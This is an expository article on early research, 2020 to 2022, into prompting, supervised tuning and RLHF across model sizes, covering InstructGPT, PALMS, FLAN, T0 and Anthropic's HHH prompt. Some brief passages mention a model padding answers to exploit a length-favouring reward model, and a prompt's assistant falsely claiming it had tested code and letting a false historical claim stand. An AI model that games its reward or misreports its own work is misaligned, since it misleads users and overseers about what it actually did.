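# Prompted Assistant Baselines, Context Distillation and InstructGPT: Early Evidence on Tuning and Model Size, 2021–2022

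## Language models, prompts and tuning in 2021

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. In pretraining, developers run the model over a huge collection of web pages, books and other writing, and adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting each next token, a word or piece of a word. The result is called a base model. The best-known base model in 2021 was GPT-3, which OpenAI had published in 2020 and whose largest version had 175 billion parameters.

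A base model continues text, but developers wanted assistants that answer questions and carry out instructions. They could write a prompt, an opening text that makes an assistant's reply the likely continuation, and leave the model's parameters unchanged. Or they could tune the model by training it further on examples or judgements from people. In 2021 and 2022, researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories tried both methods at several model sizes. Their results are evidence on whether the benefit of prompting or tuning grows, shrinks or stays the same as models get larger.

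### From base model to assistant

A base model may continue the text of a request instead of doing what it asks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story requests. The researchers chose the prompt to illustrate this behavior, but they did not choose among the outputs. The output is a sensible prediction, since such a request could easily come from a list of writing exercises. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave a similar example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). He said that GPT-3, asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might go into gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it predicts what would follow on a random web page.

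A language model's tendency to continue patterns can be used to perform tasks. If the input contains "sea = mer", "house = maison" and then "cheese =", the likely continuation is "fromage". This is called in-context learning, because the model picks up the task from its input without any change to its parameters. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They distinguished zero-shot use, with an instruction and no examples, from one-shot and few-shot use. Few-shot usually meant 10 to 100 examples, as many as fitted into the context window, which is the text a model can process at once.

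A prompted baseline uses a prompt to set a model's general behaviour rather than to specify a single task. The developer writes some invented conversations in which an assistant answers politely and accurately, adds the user's question at the end, and lets the base model continue. Anthropic's hand-written HHH prompt of December 2021, used in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), is an example. The prompted model serves as a baseline because training is useful only if the trained model does better. Askell, Bai and colleagues liked the method because it needs little data and anyone can read the prompt. They also noted that the prompt takes up room in the context window, uses computing power every time the model runs, and may only ever produce a blend of behaviours already present in the pretraining text.

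Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes a model's parameters by continuing its training on texts that people write to show the output they want. One example instruction from Ouyang and colleagues is "Write a story about a wise frog". A contractor writes the story, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to it. SFT needs people who can write good answers, and it gives the model no examples of what to avoid.

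Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds comparisons. Researchers first developed it on simulated robots and Atari games and later used it for summarising text. In the version of Ouyang and colleagues, the process begins with SFT on human demonstrations. For a given prompt a contractor then ranks between four and nine model outputs from best to worst. From these rankings the researchers fit a reward model, a network that assigns a single number r(x, y) to an output y for a prompt x. For every pair in which a person preferred output a to output b, the fitting tries to make this loss small:

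−log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns a difference in reward into the predicted probability that the person prefers a. This probability is 50% when the rewards are equal and about 73% when a's reward is higher by 1.

Reinforcement learning comes last. The model writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters towards higher scores. The quantity that it pushes up is the reward minus a penalty:

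r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the output, π_SFT(y|x) is the probability under the SFT model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is needed because a reward model only approximates human preferences. For example, if contractors mildly favour longer answers, the reward model may reward length itself, and training without the penalty would then teach the model to pad every answer. Keeping the model close to its starting point limits how far it can exploit such errors.

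Askell and colleagues called an AI system aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless (HHH). A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task and asks for any details it needs. Honesty includes being accurate about its own abilities and being calibrated, meaning that claims it makes with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. A harmless assistant avoids offensive or discriminatory output and declines to aid dangerous acts. These criteria can conflict, as when helping one person build a bomb could harm others. OpenAI adopted a similar framework for its tuned InstructGPT models, but measured truthfulness instead of honesty because nobody could check a model's statements against its "beliefs".

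### Scores, ratings and side effects

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so researchers asked people to compare outputs. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, which is hard to interpret without knowing the opponent. Ouyang and colleagues compared each of their models with the same 175-billion-parameter SFT model because its performance was near the middle of the range.

Askell and colleagues set many pairs of models against each other, collected about 6,000 comparisons and fitted an Elo score to each model, a rating of the kind that chess players have. Only differences between scores matter. On the usual chess scale, a model with a lead of d points has an expected win rate of

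1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 Elo points therefore means winning 64% of the time, 200 points 76% and 400 points 91%. This is the reward model's curve in different units, and the Anthropic researchers fitted their Elo scores with the same loss function they used for their reward models, which they called preference models.

The choice of measurement scale can create or hide a trend. Against a fixed opponent, a gain of 100 Elo points raises a model's win rate from 50% to 64%, but from 91% to only about 95%. The benefit of tuning could therefore appear to shrink among stronger models when measured by win rate, even if the Elo gain stayed the same. Tests with a maximum score have the same problem, since a model that scores 90 out of 100 can gain at most 10 points.

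Tuning can also damage abilities it was not meant to change. The loss of performance on other tasks that an alignment method causes is called an alignment tax, and a gain is called an alignment bonus. When Ouyang and colleagues applied RLHF on customers' prompts, scores fell on tests of reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. They recovered much of the loss by mixing some of the original pretraining text into the training. In its announcement of InstructGPT, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI said that developers are less likely to adopt an alignment technique that makes their models worse at things people care about. If the tax fell as models grew, that would be a benefit of scale even if the gain in assistant behaviour did not increase with model size.

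### Gain at a given size and size equivalence

There are two common ways to measure how much tuning helps. The gain at a given size is the tuned model's score minus the score of an untuned model of the same size. Size equivalence is how much larger an untuned model must be to match a tuned one.

An invented example shows how far apart they can be. A small model scores 30 on some test of assistant behaviour before tuning and 50 after. A model with a hundred times as many parameters scores 45 before tuning. Its score after tuning could be 75 or 55:

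| | Untuned | Tuned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Large model, if the gain grows | 45 | 75 | 30 |
| Large model, if the gain shrinks | 45 | 55 | 10 |

Both versions support the headline "small tuned model beats untuned model a hundred times its size", because 50 is more than 45. A line of algebra explains why the headline cannot settle the trend. The small tuned model wins whenever

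gain of the small model > untuned score of the large model − untuned score of the small model

which here is 20 > 15. The gain of the large model does not occur in the inequality, so it could be anything.

In OpenAI's most quoted result of the period, people preferred the outputs of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The researchers also concluded that RLHF improved helpfulness "more so than a 100x model size increase". These comparisons between tuning and model size are useful to anyone deciding whether to spend money on tuning or on a bigger model. Showing how the effect of tuning changes with model size requires tuned and untuned scores at several sizes.

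Size equivalence also depends heavily on how fast untuned models improve with size. In the example, a hundredfold increase in size adds 15 points, or 7.5 for each factor of ten. At that rate, an untuned model would need to be about 460 times the size of the small one to reach 50, a gain of 20 points. If the hundredfold increase had added only 5 points, the same 20-point gain would be equivalent to increasing size by a factor of a hundred million. On some measures, untuned models get worse with size. Askell and colleagues found that the toxicity of the text their unprompted models produced rose steadily with parameter count. On such a measure, no larger untuned model would match the tuned one, and an enormous size equivalence would reflect the futility of scale more than the power of tuning.

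"Untuned" can also mean either the bare base model or the base model with a prompt. Suppose a prompt raises the small model's score from 30 to 35 and the large model's from 45 to 60, and tuning raises them to 50 and 75. Compared with the bare base models, the gain from tuning grows from 20 to 30 with model size. Compared with the prompted models, it is 15 at both sizes. Two researchers could therefore correctly draw different conclusions from the same data, depending on which baseline they used.

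### Reasons to expect either trend

In-context learning gives the most direct reason to expect prompts to help more as models grow. Brown and colleagues tested eight models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, few-shot performance rose faster with size than zero-shot performance, so examples in the input helped large models more. The researchers warned against treating that average as a rigorous measure, but they also saw the gap widen on many individual tasks. A prompted baseline that improves quickly with size is harder for tuning to beat.

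Forgetting is another reason model size might affect tuning. Training on new data tends to lower a network's performance on what it learned before, and a model that loses less should keep more of the benefit of tuning. In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) trained image classifiers on one set of categories and then on another. A model with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% accuracy on the original categories, while one with 86.7 million lost less than half a percent. Larger size reduced forgetting only in pretrained networks. The evidence on language models was preliminary, and Askell and colleagues suggested the link between forgetting and low alignment taxes only as a possibility.

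Later work on language models supports the idea, with complications. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on text from twelve domains and measured how much worse they became at predicting pretraining text. In their fitted formula, this damage is proportional to 1/N^α, plus a small constant, where N is the number of parameters. For scientific papers α was 0.74, so a tenfold increase in model size cut the damage to less than a fifth. However, including just 1% pretraining text in the fine-tuning data was enough to prevent forgetting. If that works at every size, large models lose much of this advantage.

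*An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2023) trained models of up to 7.1 billion parameters on a succession of instruction tasks and found the reverse pattern, with larger models forgetting more. The larger models had also started from higher scores, and all sizes ended at roughly the same level, so part of the disagreement may just be that a model with a higher starting score can drop further.

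The length of pretraining is another confounder. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that pretraining a one-billion-parameter model for longer improved the base model but made it worse after fine-tuning, including fine-tuning on Anthropic's human-feedback data. Anthropic's 2021 models were all trained on 400 billion tokens, which is about 30,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 8 for the largest. Small models in such a series might respond badly to tuning mainly because they were trained on so many tokens per parameter, rather than because of size itself.

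On the other hand, large models may need less help. On the HHH test questions that Askell and colleagues wrote, larger models did somewhat better even without a prompt, which the researchers attributed to having made no effort to separate alignment from general ability. Large models may also need fewer examples. According to *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), Hernandez and colleagues found in 2021 that pretraining helps networks with more parameters more when they learn a new task. If scale alone accounts for some good behaviour, tuning has less room to improve it. The toxicity result is a reason not to assume this for every measure, since the larger base models had more toxicity to correct.

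OpenAI suggested that its training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining, too little to teach the model much that was new. If so, the advantage of tuning over prompting could either grow or shrink with model size. It could grow because a larger model has more abilities to unlock, or shrink if a good prompt can unlock most of them without training.

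## Earlier results on tuning and model size, 2020 to 2021

Between September 2020 and October 2021, four teams tuned language models at more than one size, and their results differed on how size affects the benefit of tuning. Training on eighty hand-written answers improved the largest version of GPT-3 more than the smaller ones. Training on dozens of language tasks made Google's models better at new tasks if they had at least 68 billion parameters, and worse if they had 8 billion or fewer. Human feedback improved summaries at both sizes OpenAI tried, but whether the improvement grew or shrank with size depends on the baseline.

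### Small tuned models against larger ones

OpenAI applied RLHF to a single task, summarization, before it used the method to build a general assistant. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used Reddit posts, whose writers often add a short summary marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). They kept 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens and used SFT to train models with 1.3, 3, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters on these summaries. They then applied RLHF at 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, using about 65,000 comparisons in which paid labellers chose the better of two summaries.

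Labellers compared each model's summaries with those written by the original posters. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries 61% of the time, and those of a supervised model ten times as large 43% of the time. Feedback therefore improved the summaries more than a tenfold increase in parameters did. Both models had gone through SFT, so the comparison measures what feedback adds to supervised tuning, not what tuning adds to a base model.

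It is hard to say how much more than ten times larger a supervised model would have to be to reach a 61% win rate, and it might never reach that rate at any size. SFT trains a model to imitate the summaries that Reddit users wrote, and a perfect imitator would win only about half of its comparisons with them. It might do slightly better here, because the researchers had every model pick its most likely token at each step, which could filter out some of the users' sloppiness. A ratio of parameter counts does not express the difference between the two methods well, because they had different targets.

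The SFT and human-feedback models also used data of different quality. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers, monitored how often the labellers agreed with the researchers' own judgements, and dismissed the weakest. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours. The researchers acknowledged that a fair test would have spent similar effort on writing good summaries for SFT, which they considered too expensive. Some of the human-feedback models' advantage may therefore come from careful labelling rather than the training method.

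The feedback models also wrote longer summaries. The researchers estimated that, at 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the gap between feedback and supervised training. After they corrected for length, labellers still preferred that feedback model's summaries to the Reddit authors' own about 65% of the time.

A year later, researchers in the BigScience collaboration reported a similar size equivalence for instruction tuning, which is SFT on many existing language tasks phrased as plain-language requests. For *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021) invited the research community to write the requests, and 36 people contributed. In one request, the administrator of a question-and-answer website asks whether two questions are the same and can be merged. The researchers trained an 11-billion-parameter model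 called T0 on 39 datasets, with an average of about eight phrasings per dataset.

T0 was tested on 11 datasets from four kinds of task that were left out of its training. One kind was natural language inference, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of the 11 datasets with about a sixteenth of the parameters, and without any examples in its input.

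The comparison between T0 and GPT-3 depends on prompt wording. The published GPT-3 scores came from a single prompt per dataset, while T0's were medians over many. When Webson and colleagues tested GPT-3 with ten prompts on one inference dataset, it scored 58.8% with the published prompt, below the 63.5% OpenAI had reported. Its median score with the other nine was 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. T0's lead would therefore be larger if GPT-3 were given a typical prompt rather than a carefully chosen one.

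Prompt wording could also hurt T0. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, T0's median accuracy was 33.65%, below GPT-3's. The median rose to 57.93% when the researchers deleted the instructions and let the model complete the text. Because changing only the prompts raised accuracy by 24 points, any estimate of size equivalence on such a test is fragile.

### Gains at the same size

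Stiennon and colleagues also tried their Reddit-trained models on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Labellers rated the summaries from 1 to 7. The researchers also tested base models with a few articles and good summaries in the prompt, so there are scores for three versions of each size:

| Parameters | Prompted base model | SFT on Reddit | RLHF on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 4.11 | 4.26 | 4.86 |
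| 6.7 billion | 4.60 | 4.41 | 5.25 |

As model size increases, the feedback models' gain over the supervised models grows from 0.60 to 0.84, while their gain over the prompted base models shrinks from 0.75 to 0.65. Both comparisons use the same ratings.

Between 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, the prompted base model improved by 0.49, while the model fine-tuned on Reddit posts with supervised learning improved by only 0.15. As a result, the supervised model was slightly better than the prompted one at the smaller size and slightly worse at the larger. The prompt had an advantage because it contained news articles, while the tuned models had trained only on Reddit posts. This advantage is realistic, since a developer can change the examples in a prompt much more easily than a model's training data.

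This is weak evidence for a trend because there are only two model sizes, the published scores have no error margins, and a fall from 0.75 to 0.65 could easily be noise. The summaries also differed in length. The researchers estimated how much each model's rating rose per extra 100 characters, and a rough correction using those estimates shrinks all four gains but doesn't reverse either trend.

The gain over SFT may also have grown with model size partly because the reward models improved. In these experiments, each summarising model was trained against a reward model of the same size. On news summaries, the 1.3-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labellers 62.4% of the time and the 6.7-billion one 66.5%, almost as often as labellers agreed with each other. The larger summarising model therefore had better feedback as well as more capacity to learn. A small model trained against the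 large reward model might have gained more than 0.60.

The best evidence that the gain from tuning grows with model size over a wider range of sizes came from a much smaller dataset. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021), working at OpenAI, tuned eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 80 questions and answers. They first wrote down positions on eight sensitive topics, for example that beauty is subjective and that the model should not diagnose illnesses. A professional writer then answered their questions. Seventy questions covered broad subjects such as housing in San Francisco, and ten targeted topics on which earlier results had been weak.

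To check whether good prose alone would improve the models, they tuned a control version at each size on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. Then they asked every model 40 new questions, five per topic, and collected three answers to each. Three people rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the written position, without knowing which model produced it. A classifier also scored the answers for toxicity.

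The training changed the answer to the question "Who is the most beautiful person?" The 175-billion-parameter base model described an old man who had reached the end of his life "healthy, wealthy and wise". The tuned model replied that it depends on who you ask, and then discussed culture and inner beauty.

In these tests, tuned models had higher ratings and lower toxicity than base models of the same size, and Solaiman and Dennison reported the largest improvements in the largest models. The largest base model was the most toxic base model, but its tuned version was the least toxic model of all. The control models fell in between, so tuning on good prose accounted for part of the effect.

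For the 175-billion-parameter model, the average rating across the eight topics rose from 2.88 to 3.92. The gain ranged from 1.80 points on human characteristics and behaviour to 0.21 on terrorism.

Solaiman and Dennison suggested that there might be a scaling law in which models need "linearly fewer examples" as they grow exponentially. Their experiment does not test this, because every model trained on the same 80 examples. They had chosen roughly that number from trials on the 175-billion-parameter model alone, where measures such as punctuation and answer length mostly stopped improving at about 60 examples. Smaller models may have needed more. The experiment supports the claim that a fixed, very small dataset changes large models more than small ones, but it does not show how the gain would vary with model size if each model had as much data as it could use.

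The tuning had little effect on performance on other tasks, at least in the largest model. On 17 of 18 tests, including arithmetic, trivia and unscrambling words, the tuned 175-billion-parameter model scored within two percentage points of the base model. Of all 18 tests, it scored lower on 12 and higher on 6. The researchers tested only this size, so the results don't show whether the alignment tax falls with scale.

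In the PALMS paper, Solaiman and Dennison also did not compare tuning with a prompt. They asked whether placing the examples in the model's input could have the same effect, but the 80 examples would not all have fit in GPT-3's context window. Since in-context learning improves with model size, comparing against a prompted baseline might have reduced the growth they observed in the effect of tuning.

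Google's results were much less favourable to small models. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tuned a 137-billion-parameter base model on instructions made from 62 existing datasets, with ten phrasings for each dataset. They called the tuned model FLAN. They sorted the datasets into twelve groups by type of task, and to test FLAN on one type, they trained a version without any dataset from that group. With its best phrasings, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had examples in its input.

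GPT-3 is only slightly larger than FLAN, so that result is weak evidence about the effect of size. To test this effect directly, the researchers tuned models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters on about 40 tasks. They then compared each model's performance with and without tuning on three groups of tasks they had left out: natural language inference, commonsense reasoning, and factual questions without a source text to consult. Tuning substantially improved the two largest models but made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse.

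Wei and colleagues suggested that learning 40 tasks might use up a small model's entire capacity, leaving it worse at other tasks. A large model would learn the tasks and still have room for the general skill of following instructions, which it could apply to new ones. They presented this as a possible explanation and did not test it. The same pattern could also arise if small models forget more of what they learned in pretraining when they are tuned on the 40 tasks.

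T0 is a counterexample to the simplest version of the capacity argument, which is that learning about 40 tasks fills an 8-billion-parameter model and leaves no room for new ones. Webson and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter version on 39 datasets, about as many as the tasks in Google's size experiment. By that argument it should have had no spare capacity either, but it did better on unseen tasks than the same model without the tuning.

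Webson and colleagues suggested two reasons for the disagreement. First, they had built T0 on T5, which learned to fill in missing pieces of text before it learned to continue text, and they argued that this kind of pretraining works better. Second, their instructions were longer and more varied. They had some evidence that variety matters, since T0's median score rose on 8 of 11 test datasets when they increased the number of phrasings per dataset from one to an average of 5.7. In Google's experiments, however, extra phrasings had made almost no difference.

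The training settings also differed widely, which Webson and colleagues did not list as a possible cause. They used the same optimiser as the Google team, but with a learning rate about 33 times as high and more than a hundred times as many tokens per training batch. Because so many things differed, the comparison cannot establish why small models gained in one case and lost in the other. It does show that instruction tuning does not always harm models below 8 billion parameters.

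### How the tuning and the test shaped the trend

The baseline explains part of the disagreement. For the news summaries, the direction of the trend depended on the baseline. On toxicity, the untuned models got worse with size, so the gain from tuning could grow with size even if all the tuned models were equally good.

The tests also differed in how closely they resembled the training data. Solaiman and Dennison trained on questions with measured, factual answers and tested for the same kind of answer to other questions. Only 6 of the 40 test questions had a similar question in the training data, but the format and the desired attitude were the same throughout. Wei and colleagues tested types of task that were absent from training. If their capacity explanation is right, the 8-billion-parameter model learned its 40 training tasks and would have shown a gain on them, even though it got worse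 at new ones.

The training runs also differed in how much they could damage a model. Training on 80 short answers, seen twice at a low learning rate, leaves most of a model unchanged. The Google team trained for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens, or about 246 million tokens, which is thousands of times as much text. That much training gives a small model more opportunity to lose abilities, so a loss on unseen tasks is more plausible than after 80 examples.

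The results may also depend on what the models had to learn from tuning. Solaiman and Dennison speculated that their models were drawing on similar text from pretraining, and OpenAI later made a similar suggestion that tuning "unlocks" existing abilities. That would explain how so few examples could have a larger effect on larger models.

Even at one model size, the benefit of instruction tuning could depend on the task. On seven commonsense and coreference tasks (coreference means working out what a word such as "she" refers to), the 137-billion-parameter FLAN beat its base model on only three. Many of these tasks involve finishing a sentence or passage, which a base model already does. Wei and colleagues concluded that tuning is not useful where instructions are largely redundant. Adding examples to the input also improved the tuned model's results on every group of tasks, so tuning had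 not made prompting obsolete.

Instruction tuning on academic datasets also differs from training an assistant. Most of the tests had a fixed correct answer, while people ask assistants for stories, advice and explanations. OpenAI later trained GPT-3 on both the FLAN and T0 collections to compare the results with InstructGPT. Of the work in 2021, Solaiman and Dennison's was the closest to assistant behaviour, but it had no prompted baseline. Stiennon and colleagues had a prompted baseline at two model sizes, and the gain from human feedback over that baseline was slightly smaller in the larger model.

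## Anthropic's hand-written assistant prompt, December 2021

In its first paper, Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers had founded earlier in 2021, measured what a prompt alone does for an assistant's behaviour across a wide range of model sizes. None of those four teams had done this. Askell and colleagues put one hand-written prompt in front of base models of different sizes and tested the models with and without it. They write in the abstract that the "benefits from modest interventions increase with model size". Several of their results support this, but in two of the tests the prompted models also got extra help in the wording of the question, and the test with human raters included no plain base models.

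### The prompt and the models

The HHH prompt begins with a short description of an AI assistant that tries to be helpful, polite, honest and "humble-but-knowledgeable". Fourteen invented conversations follow, and the whole prompt is about 4,600 words long. Catherine Olsson and Jared Kaplan wrote it "in an ad hoc manner" before any of the tests existed, and did not try to optimise it for high scores. The paper links to the full text, which jareddk posted as *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*.

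In the first conversation, a user asks whether it matters if you salt the water for spaghetti. When the user doubts the answer, the assistant suggests cooking two small pots and tasting both. In other conversations, it explains the abstract of a famous physics paper, drafts an essay on the space programme, and writes a Python function that flattens nested dictionaries. In two long conversations, it helps one user work out what to say about a friend's parenting and goes through a list of emergency symptoms with another who has a tingling hand. The assistant often asks a question before answering and often admits it is unsure.

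None of the 14 conversations shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request. In the closest case, it declines to take sides on a contested question. A user asks whether women should stay home and be housewives, demands "the right answer" and gets annoyed. The assistant won't say what people should do, but points out that, according to the United Nations, women have a right to work outside the home.

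The assistant in these conversations isn't always accurate, although the paper describes it as always polite, helpful and accurate. When one user claims that Thomas Jefferson wrote most of the US Constitution, the assistant doesn't correct this, although Jefferson was a diplomat in Paris when the convention drafted it. A beginner's programming lesson includes a loop that would not run in Python because its first word is capitalized. These errors probably made little difference, but they fit the description of the prompt as a quick draft. Apart from a short version used in one test, the researchers report results for this draft only. Webson and colleagues had shown how much scores can depend on a prompt's wording, so a size trend measured with one prompt may be partly due to that prompt.

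The models were much better suited to studying the effect of size. Askell and colleagues trained seven, with 13 million, 42 million, 197 million, 810 million, 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, a 4,000-fold range. All seven had the same proportions and the same training data, which was 90% natural language and 10% Python code. They could process 8,192 tokens at once, but the HHH prompt left only about 1,500 for anything else.

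### Choosing the better of two replies

For their main test, the researchers wrote about 200 questions, each with a better and a worse reply. About 50 questions tested helpfulness, about 50 honesty and about 50 harmlessness, and about 50 more were classed as "other". In one harmlessness question, someone asks for a knife large and sharp enough to decapitate a small woman, and the better reply declines to help while the worse one recommends a machete.

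The models didn't write anything in this test. The researchers calculated a score for each reply, and counted the model as correct if the better reply scored higher. The score for a reply a to a question q was

log [P(a|q) / P(a)]

Here P(a|q) is the probability the model assigns to the reply when it follows the question, and P(a) is the probability it assigns to the same reply without the question. The score is high if the question makes the reply much more likely.

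An invented example shows why the researchers divided by P(a). Suppose the short reply "I'm not sure" has a probability of 1 in 1,000 whether or not the question comes first, while a detailed thirty-word reply has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ after the question and 10⁻⁴⁶ without it. The short reply is far more probable, because every extra word makes a text less likely. But the question doesn't change the short reply's probability, so its score is log 1 = 0. The question makes the detailed reply a million times more likely, so its score is the natural logarithm of a million, about 13.8. A more common method averages the probability over the tokens of a reply, which corrects for length but still favours stock phrases that could follow any question. The researchers reported that the choice of method made a significant difference to the results.

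Larger models did somewhat better even without the prompt. With the prompt, accuracy was higher and rose faster with size, so on this test the improvement from the prompt grew with model size. Larger prompted models also tended to do better in each category, including harmlessness, which Askell and colleagues took as a sign that models were generalizing beyond what the prompt demonstrated.

This is the paper's most direct evidence that prompting helps larger models more, but the test is small. If a model gets 65% right, the standard error is about 3 percentage points on all 200 questions and about 7 on the 50 questions in one category. Comparing the prompted and unprompted models on the same questions removes some of this noise, but the trend in any one category is still too noisy to support strong conclusions.

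Olsson and Kaplan wrote the prompt first, and then they and many colleagues wrote most of the test questions, so the better replies may sound like the assistant in the prompt. In the knife example, the refusal is apologetic, uses the first person and mentions wanting to be helpful, while the machete reply is blunt. A model could choose correctly by recognising the assistant's voice, without picking up anything about harm. Larger models are presumably better at recognising a voice from 14 samples, so this would also make the gain grow with model size. Questions in which the polite reply is the harmful one would help separate the two explanations.

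The models scored highest on honesty, which the researchers found "a bit ironic" because the same models made things up when people talked to them. They wrote that their honesty questions were probably the most closely tied to general ability, since they partly measure accuracy. The test also has the same correct reply for every model, from 13 million parameters to 52 billion, even though whether a reply such as "I don't know" is honest depends on what the model knows.

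### TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA gave a second, external measure of honesty. Its questions invite common misconceptions, and its makers designed it so that larger models would do worse, since a model that predicts human writing better is also more likely to repeat human mistakes. In the multiple-choice version that Askell and colleagues used, the model is correct if it gives the true answer a higher probability than any of the false ones.

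The TruthfulQA evaluation tested context distillation, which trains the prompt's effect into a model's weights, so it provides only indirect evidence about the prompt itself. Distillation slightly improved the largest models' scores. The first version of the paper used what the researchers later called a "very non-standard formulation" of the task. After TruthfulQA's creators pointed this out, the researchers switched to the official method, which adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Two other scoring methods changed the scores a great deal but left the trends with model size much the same.

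The researchers tested the untreated models both with the dialogue labels and with a bare question and answer. They reported results for the bare format because it worked very slightly better, which made the comparison fair to those models in this respect.

According to a footnote, Olsson and Kaplan wrote the HHH prompt before TruthfulQA was available. When the researchers used some of TruthfulQA's own examples as a prompt instead, scores improved much more. They inferred that TruthfulQA "is not a difficult alignment challenge on its own". The small gain from the HHH prompt was therefore only a small part of what prompting could achieve on this test. The footnote gives no results by model size, so it is unclear whether the better prompt would have helped large models more or helped every size about equally.

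### Toxicity

For the toxicity test, the researchers drew 1,000 sentence openings at random from a public collection of about 100,000, half labelled toxic and half non-toxic. Each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every opening. An automatic detector scored each continuation from 0 to 1, and the researchers averaged the scores.

The larger base models were more toxic, so the prompt had more to correct. The prompt lowered toxicity significantly after non-toxic openings. After toxic openings, the reduction grew with model size and appeared mostly in models with at least 13 billion parameters. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the prompt moved continuations from a cluster of high toxicity scores to a cluster of low ones, roughly offsetting the increase in toxicity that came with size.

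The appendix reports two more measures, the highest score among the 25 continuations and the share of continuations that score above 0.5. After toxic openings, the prompt lowered the highest score in the larger models but raised it in the smaller ones. The share above 0.5 followed the same general pattern. Both measures are weak evidence because they varied a lot and did not change smoothly with model size. They suggest that the prompt may have made small models' output slightly worse, rather than just failing to improve it.

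The bigger difficulty is that the prompted and unprompted models did different tasks. An unprompted model received only the opening of a sentence. A prompted model received the HHH prompt, followed by a user's request for help completing the sentence and to "say something non-toxic". The researchers also wrote the start of the assistant's reply, in which the assistant promised a non-harmful completion. The distilled models got the same request.

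The request could have produced the trend by itself, even if the 14 conversations had no effect on toxicity. A small model that makes little use of instructions would change little, while a large one would follow the instruction to be "non-toxic", so the reduction would grow with size. The missing control is a base model that gets the request without the HHH prompt. But a base model may need the conversations before it treats a request as something to act on, in which case the request and the prompt worked together. That would still be useful to a developer who can word every request, but it is not evidence that the assistant's general character makes it less toxic when nobody asks.

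The appendix also reports that the prompted models sometimes went on to write the user's next message, typically something like "Thanks! This looks great!". These messages lowered the average toxicity by more than the prompt itself did. To keep this from affecting the main results, the researchers stopped the models from producing the label that opens the user's turn. They also warned that toxicity detectors can be biased against some minorities, and that methods designed specifically to reduce toxicity, such as filtering the training data, can achieve much larger reductions.

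### Coding and Lambada

Askell and colleagues also checked whether the prompt damaged abilities it was not meant to change. To test coding, they used models trained on a further 100 billion tokens of Python. The models had to write the body of a function from its name, inputs and a description of what it should do. Some problems came from HumanEval, which OpenAI had published with its Codex models, and others from QuixBugs, a set of buggy programs that they had adapted to the same format.

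On both sets, the smaller models did significantly worse with the HHH prompt (an alignment tax), while the 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models did noticeably better (an alignment bonus). The researchers attributed the tax to the prompt confusing small models.

Here too the wording of the task differed. With the prompt, the user asks for help with a function, and the assistant replies that it has "tested this function myself" and knows it to be correct. This is an odd claim for an honest assistant, since the model had tested nothing. The model then has to continue the function from its opening lines. Public code contains both working and broken functions. When a function follows a claim that it is correct, working code becomes the likelier continuation, at least for a model that can connect an English sentence to the quality of the code after it. Probably only a large model can. The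 bonus might therefore come largely from the assistant's claim to have tested the function.

The prompt itself might also have helped, but in a way that has little to do with alignment. Two of its 14 conversations are about Python, and one contains a complete function. These are examples of the task, and Brown and colleagues had already found that examples in the input help larger models more.

The extra training on Python may be partly responsible for the small models' losses. Askell and colleagues remarked that the larger models had evidently not lost their ability to process the English in the prompt. The smaller ones may have lost some of it, given the evidence that small networks forget more, and several thousand words about spaghetti and parenting would then be mostly noise in front of the code. If so, the tax on small models comes from tuning them on code and then prompting them in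 English, and an ordinary small base model might not have shown it. The paper does not compare the two kinds of model.

In the second test, Lambada, a model predicts the last word of a passage from a novel. The prompt lowered accuracy slightly, and the drop did not depend significantly on model size. The passage was presented as a draft the assistant offered after the user asked for a story, so some of the drop may come from this framing rather than from the prompt.

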